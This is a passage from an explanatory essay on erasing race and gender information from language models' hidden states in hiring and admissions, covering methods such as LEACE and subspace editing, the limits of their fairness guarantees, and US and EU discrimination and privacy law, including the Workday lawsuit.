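Groups with equal means can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose women's representations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and men's around a circle of radius 3, both centred on (0, 0). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But a classifier that adds the squares of the two coordinates gets 1 for every woman and 9 for every man, so it identifies everyone's gender.

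A linear decision rule can also treat the groups differently. An employer that accepts everyone whose first number is above 2 would accept 27% of the men and none of the women, even though the average score is 0 in both groups. *LEACE* describes its guarantee as a form of statistical parity, but the parity is in average scores, and acceptance rates after a cut-off can still differ.

Some newer methods target nonlinear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network as the probe and uses its gradients to find a different direction to remove for each representation. Akbari and colleagues could still recover race after applying the best earlier removal methods, although their own method did better. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.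 In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in an encrypted form that nobody could find and remove.

### Setting a direction to its midpoint

Affine concept editing, the method that Karvonen and Marks used on hiring decisions, gives every hidden state the same value along one direction. Let v be a hidden state and u a direction of length 1 that separates the groups. The projection ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. The edit is

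v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Because u has length 1, the new projection is ⟨v, u⟩ − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) = b. If the groups' average projections are 3 and −1, then b is 1. A hidden state with a projection of 4 moves down by 3, and one with a projection of −1 moves up by 2, so both end at 1. The part of each hidden state at right angles to u stays the same.

Setting every projection to zero would also make the groups equal along u. But 0 is closer to −1 than to 3, so the model might then treat everyone more like members of the second group. The problem is worse if both averages are far from zero. With averages of 103 and 99, zeroing moves each hidden state by about 100, while the midpoint edit moves a typical one by 2. In early tests, Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers. They suggest this may be because Gemma-3's hidden states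 are unusually large.

The edit meets LEACE's condition only if u points exactly along the difference between the group means. Karvonen and Marks divided each component of that difference by its standard deviation, which generally changes its direction, so the means may still differ slightly after the edit. The evidence for their method is therefore its measured effect on decisions rather than a mathematical guarantee.

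### Race subspaces in admissions and hiring

Nguyen and Tan looked for a whole set of directions, or subspace, instead of a single one. Their method takes two applications, s and t, and copies part of the hidden state for s into the hidden state for t:

H′ = P⊥H(t) + P_R H(s)

Here P_R keeps the part inside the subspace R, and P⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts R until the resulting decision matches the one the model would make if application t had the name from application s.

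In new tests, Gemma's decisions matched in up to 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases, compared with about half by chance. LLaMA's best figure was 72%. Gemma's subspace had 500 dimensions, out of 2,048 in its hidden state. Training rewarded capturing anything about a name that affected the decision, so the subspace may also contain information about gender or how common a name is.

The researchers then either replaced everyone's values in this subspace with the average over all races or deleted that part of the hidden state. They made the edit at the last token in one layer of Gemma.

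| Task | Edit | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | None | 13.54 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Admissions | Averaging | 5.75 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Admissions | Deletion | 2.60 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Hiring | None | 8.55 | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Hiring | Averaging | 5.31 | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
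| Hiring | Deletion | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In admissions, it also turned a 12-point gap favouring White applicants over Black applicants into a 5-point gap favouring Black applicants. Deletion worked better than averaging in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. LLaMA's bias score fell by 32% in admissions, but attempts to reduce it in hiring failed.

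One of their controls replaced Gemma's entire hidden state at that point with an average. This removes at least as much information about race as averaging part of it, but the bias score in admissions fell only to 11.94. Later layers can still get the name from earlier tokens, so erasing race at one point doesn't prevent the model from using it. The narrower edit's success must therefore depend partly on how it changes the later computation.

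The edit also transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan applied the subspace from admissions to three other situations:

- In hiring, averaging lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But deleting 500 random dimensions lowered it to 3.95.
- When the prompt presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.
- When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire hidden state did almost as well (5.05).

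The differences in Gemma's acceptance rates between racial groups also depended on how the prompt indicated race. When the prompt stated race explicitly, Gemma accepted 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups.

Nguyen and Tan conclude that these models represent race differently in different decision settings. Karvonen and Marks had more success transferring race and gender directions from artificial scenarios to real résumés. They used larger models and edited every token in every layer, and either difference could explain the better result.

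### What guarding guarantees about decisions

If no classifier can predict an applicant's group from a representation better than chance, whether measured by accuracy or by loss, then the representation has the same distribution in every group. Any decision based only on that representation will therefore accept the same share of each group, which is known as demographic parity. The guarantee doesn't apply if the decision also uses other information, such as a name that the model can still access through another token.

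For linear classifiers, the guarantee depends on the measure. Any yes/no decision can serve as a guess about group, by guessing A for everyone accepted and B for everyone rejected. If the groups are the same size and A has the higher acceptance rate, the guess is right with probability

1/2 + (acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B)/2

If no linear classifier can predict which of two groups people belong to more than 51% of the time, the groups' acceptance rates under any linear decision can differ by at most 2 percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. The bound requires low accuracy, but LEACE ensures only that probes can't reduce their loss. In the example with circles, the employer's cut-off predicts gender correctly 63% of the time.

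The bound also fails for decisions with more than two outcomes. Suppose a linear classifier sorts applicants into four categories whose boundaries divide the representation space into quarters. If women are in two opposite quarters and men in the other two, an applicant's category reveals their gender, even if a linear probe can't predict gender from the representation. Ravfogel and colleagues searched for such classifiers on edited BERT representations and found that four to eight categories were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. They designed these classifiers to reveal gender, so an ordinary occupation classifier may reveal much less.

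Even complete guarding doesn't guarantee equalised odds. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and an employer selects 45% of each group. The table shows the best the employer can do with 100 people in each group.

| Group | Qualified selected | Unqualified selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 60 (75%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 45 of 100 |
| B | 30 of 30 (100%) | 15 of 70 (21%) | 45 of 100 |

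Qualified members of A have a worse chance than qualified members of B, and the employer has to select 15 unqualified people. No other selection solves the problem. If qualified people in both groups had the same chance t, and unqualified people the same chance f, equal selection rates would require

0.6t + 0.4f = 0.3t + 0.7f

This is true only if t = f, in which case qualifications make no difference to the decision.

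Equal rates of qualification make it possible to satisfy both criteria, but don't guarantee it. Elazar and Goldberg argued that guarding ensures equalised odds if the data are balanced. They show that the selection rates for qualified and unqualified people add up to the same total in each group, then conclude that the rates themselves are equal, which doesn't follow. If half of each group is qualified, a system could select all the qualified members of A and all the unqualified members of B. It would select half of each group, so nobody could infer a person's group from the decision, but it would treat the two groups in opposite ways.

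To get equalised odds from a representation, an engineer has to remove demographic information from it separately for qualified and unqualified people. *Null It Out* moves in this direction by training each probe on people from a single occupation, though it doesn't claim to guarantee any fairness measure.

Changing the decision rule gives an employer more control. With accurate scores, a single cut-off could accept 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which satisfies equalised odds, while separate cut-offs could accept 45% of each. Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust an existing classifier's decisions to satisfy equalised odds, but the adjustment requires each person's group at the time of the decision. An eraser such as LEACE needs group labels only for the data used to fit it. However, its guarantee holds exactly only for those data, and new applicants may differ from them.

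### When the attribute is relevant

Demographic parity is harder to justify when the groups really differ in what the decision is about. Suppose a disease affects 10% of women and 1% of men, and a system without information about patients' sex flags 5.5% of each group for treatment. At best, it misses 45% of the women with the disease and flags 4.5% of all men unnecessarily. Selective redaction would keep the patient's sex in the text to avoid this.

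*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar conflict applies to linear erasure. It studies representations of medical images that a hospital might share for one authorised purpose, such as diagnosing a collapsed lung. The aim was to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. In the data, 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% without one.

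Any score that is higher for patients with collapsed lungs will normally also be higher, on average, for patients with tubes. LEACE makes the average score the same for patients with and without tubes. If the score is still useful for diagnosis, it must then differ between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis. LEACE therefore makes the diagnosis less accurate and still leaves information about the tube.

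He and colleagues give a formula for the loss of accuracy under simplifying assumptions. Suppose a score ranks a patient with a collapsed lung above one without it 90% of the time when both patients have a tube or neither does. Given the associations in the study's data, the edited score would rank a patient with both a collapsed lung and a tube above a patient with neither only 62% of the time.

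Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, makes the means equal only among patients with the same diagnosis. The representation can still reveal the tube indirectly, because the diagnosis is evidence of a tube. On the X-rays, the method recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost for linear classifiers, with a similar amount of leakage within each diagnosis. The guarantee again covers only linear classifiers.

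The same method could hide race or sex while preserving real differences in disease rates, though He and colleagues did not test it on patients' demographics. It would also depend on accurate diagnoses. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, that group's recorded rate will be too low, and the edited representation can preserve this error along with the real differences.

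## When acting on an inferred attribute counts as discrimination

Whether an employer's use of a model is lawful depends mostly on how the employer treats applicants. An employer can discriminate unlawfully even if its model infers nothing about race, and using a model that does infer race is not necessarily discriminatory. European privacy law also restricts some inferences themselves.

### Three hiring cases

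Suppose a recruiter sees Oluchi Brennan's name, guesses that she is of Nigerian descent and rejects her for that reason. US lawyers call this disparate treatment, and EU lawyers call it direct discrimination. Relying on a generalisation that is accurate for the group does not generally excuse the decision. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make its female employees pay more into a pension scheme than men, even though women live longer on average.

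In a second case, the employer knows nothing about Brennan's background but rejects everyone with a career gap of more than six months. The rule is the same for all applicants, but it excludes more women than men because more women take time off to look after children. This is disparate impact in the US, or indirect discrimination in the EU, and it is lawful if the employer can justify the rule.

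In a third case, screening software infers from Brennan's volunteering for an asthma charity that she probably has asthma, and stores that guess. Nobody looks at it, and she gets the job. The employer has not treated her worse than anyone else, but storing a guess about her health may break EU data-protection law. The US has no equivalent general federal privacy law.

### When nobody chose the attribute

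A language model's hidden states can encode gender even when no engineer selected it as a criterion. It is hard to say which of the three cases this resembles.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, bans discrimination "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, cites a case in which the Supreme Court read these words as a test of causation. The test is whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. This resembles the causal test of whether a model uses an attribute. If Brennan's application fails under her own name but succeeds under the name Emily, the name changed the outcome, regardless of anyone's intent.

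But the same opinion describes Title VII's ban as based on motive, and an employer that bought a screening tool may have had no motive concerning race. A disparate impact claim fits this situation more easily because courts have traditionally not required intent for one.

However, disparate impact concerns groups, and Gao and colleagues found that changing a name can alter individual answers without producing a significant gap between groups. An applicant who lost an interview this way could show that the name mattered, but not that their group did worse, and might be unable to prove a motive, so neither kind of claim fits well. The mortgage study, in which hidden states distinguished the names but approval rates were almost equal, looks more like the third case.

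A model may also infer the wrong group. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU considered a case about an electricity company that had put its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. It held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. Similar reasoning might help a man to whom a model gave a lower score because it classified him as a woman.

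### How a disparate impact claim works

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991. A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
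2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. If a CV-screening model passes 30% of White applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, below the threshold. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity. The employer could defend the model by showing that people with higher scores do the job better. The applicant could then propose using the same model with race erased from its hidden states. Erasure often lowers accuracy slightly, so the two sides would probably argue over whether the edited model was equally effective.

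US employers cannot solve the problem by giving each group its own cut-off, because the 1991 law bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Discrimination law also protects everyone. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard in disparate treatment claims, and the Office of Legal Counsel believes the same applies to disparate impact. Several audits found models that favour women or Black candidates, and employers who use such models therefore also risk discrimination claims.

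### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate impact liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop that theory of liability. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

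On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. In its view, a disparity should matter only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination. It would let an employer defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would require applicants to prove both that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well. A screening model with any plausible connection to job performance would probably pass this test.

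The opinion's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal numbers will make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better. One objection is that *Griggs* imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The opinion replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent in that case. Another objection is that it is hard to see why Congress would have written "business necessity" if it meant only that a practice was convenient or helpful.

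Concept erasure could also count as intentional discrimination under the opinion, which treats even neutral measures that way if their purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that erased race from a model to hire more Black applicants might fit that description. But the opinion also presumes that blind auditions are job-related, and a model that cannot use race resembles a blind audition. Whether the edit counts as discrimination could therefore depend on the employer's reason for making it.

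Disparate impact remains part of Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Applicants can still sue privately or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

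The EEOC may soon rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission had gone to the White House for review.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent US lawsuit over automated hiring is against Workday, whose software employers use to handle applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, says that its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case continue. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but accepted that a software company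 could be liable as the agent of employers who delegate hiring tasks to it. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls the decision a landmark.

Lin later considered a disability claim about proxies. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleged that the software screened her out because of medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery, according to HR Dive. Lin had dismissed an earlier version of the claim but allowed it in June 2026 because of the new allegations, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools there. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring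 disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, Law360 reports.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest filings, which Workday made on 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which Lin provisionally allowed to proceed as a group action in May 2025. Workday wants her to break up that group and to refuse to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It says that employers made the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

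Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Most job applications fail, so both groups of employers would reject many applicants even if the features made rejection more frequent. Comparing rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off would give better evidence.

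### Sensitive inferences in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to certain categories of data, including data revealing ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and data about health or sexual orientation. An organisation needs a specific legal exception, such as explicit consent, to process such data. Sex and age are not among these categories, though discrimination law covers both.

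In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations named the official's spouse or partner. The court held that publishing this name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 the court applied similar reasoning to online orders for pharmacy medicines, holding that the orders are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

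Many CVs allow this kind of inference about ethnic origin or religion, so on the broadest reading an employer would need a special exception just to process an ordinary CV. On a narrower reading, the protection would apply only when an organisation draws the inference or makes it easy for others to draw. The cases did not concern hidden states, but the argument for protection becomes stronger once somebody trains a probe, because the organisation can then turn a list of numbers into a readable guess about a particular person.

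The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some systems that infer race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as images of faces. The text of a CV is not biometric data, so the ban does not cover the inferences discussed here. The Act classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers must examine training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent those biases.

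Article 10(5) of the 2024 text lets these providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, withhold it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to organisations that deploy AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. An employer therefore has to check the amended law for both the dates and the permission.

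### Audits need the data that organisations avoid

To find out whether a representation reveals ethnicity, an auditor has to train a probe on people whose ethnicity is known. Fitting an eraser such as LEACE requires ethnicity labels too. The trained probe is also a working ethnicity classifier that somebody could misuse.

Employers may avoid collecting such labels because of privacy law, because applicants may distrust the question, or because the results could be used against the employers in court. The lack of labels has already affected the Workday case. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits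 On AI Bias Testing*).

The US government may also collect less demographic data. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their employees. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage stereotyping and discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. The reports count employees and not applicants, so they could not have supplied the labels for a probe, but investigators can use them to decide where to look.

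Auditors sometimes guess the labels from names or addresses instead. If there are two equally large groups, and each guess is right with probability a regardless of the hiring decision, then

measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

If an auditor guesses people's groups with 80% accuracy, a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as 12. But if a model reacts to names, and the auditor's labels come from the same names, the measured gap may be larger than the gap between the real groups. In the EU, guessing someone's ethnicity may need the same legal basis as asking for it, because the inference is itself sensitive.

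A matched-pair audit avoids most of this because the auditor invents the applicants or changes the names. But it cannot show how the system treats the real mix of people who apply.

### Should regulators examine hidden states or outcomes?

One argument for examining only outcomes is that nearly every language model's hidden states reveal gender, so a regulator who penalised this would also penalise models that treat men and women alike. A judge can also understand a difference in interview rates much more easily than a probe score or a steering experiment, and that difference is closer to what discrimination law covers. Outcome tests also work on commercial models whose hidden states are secret.

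Outcome tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test, which is a reason to examine the model's internals too. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, for example, large racial gaps appeared only when the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Internal tests could reveal a dependence on race before it affects applicants. They could also help establish what caused a disparity, which US courts require and the Office of Legal Counsel wants applicants to prove more rigorously.

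Probe results are limited as a warning because nobody can yet tell from them which stored attributes will affect decisions under a new prompt. Testing more prompts would often be a more direct check. Internal access is more useful after an outcome test has found a gap between groups, because an investigator could then erase the attribute from the model and rerun the same applications. If the gap closed and the ranking of applicants within each group stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that the model had used the attribute. The edited model could then be proposed as the less discriminatory alternative in the third step of a US claim.
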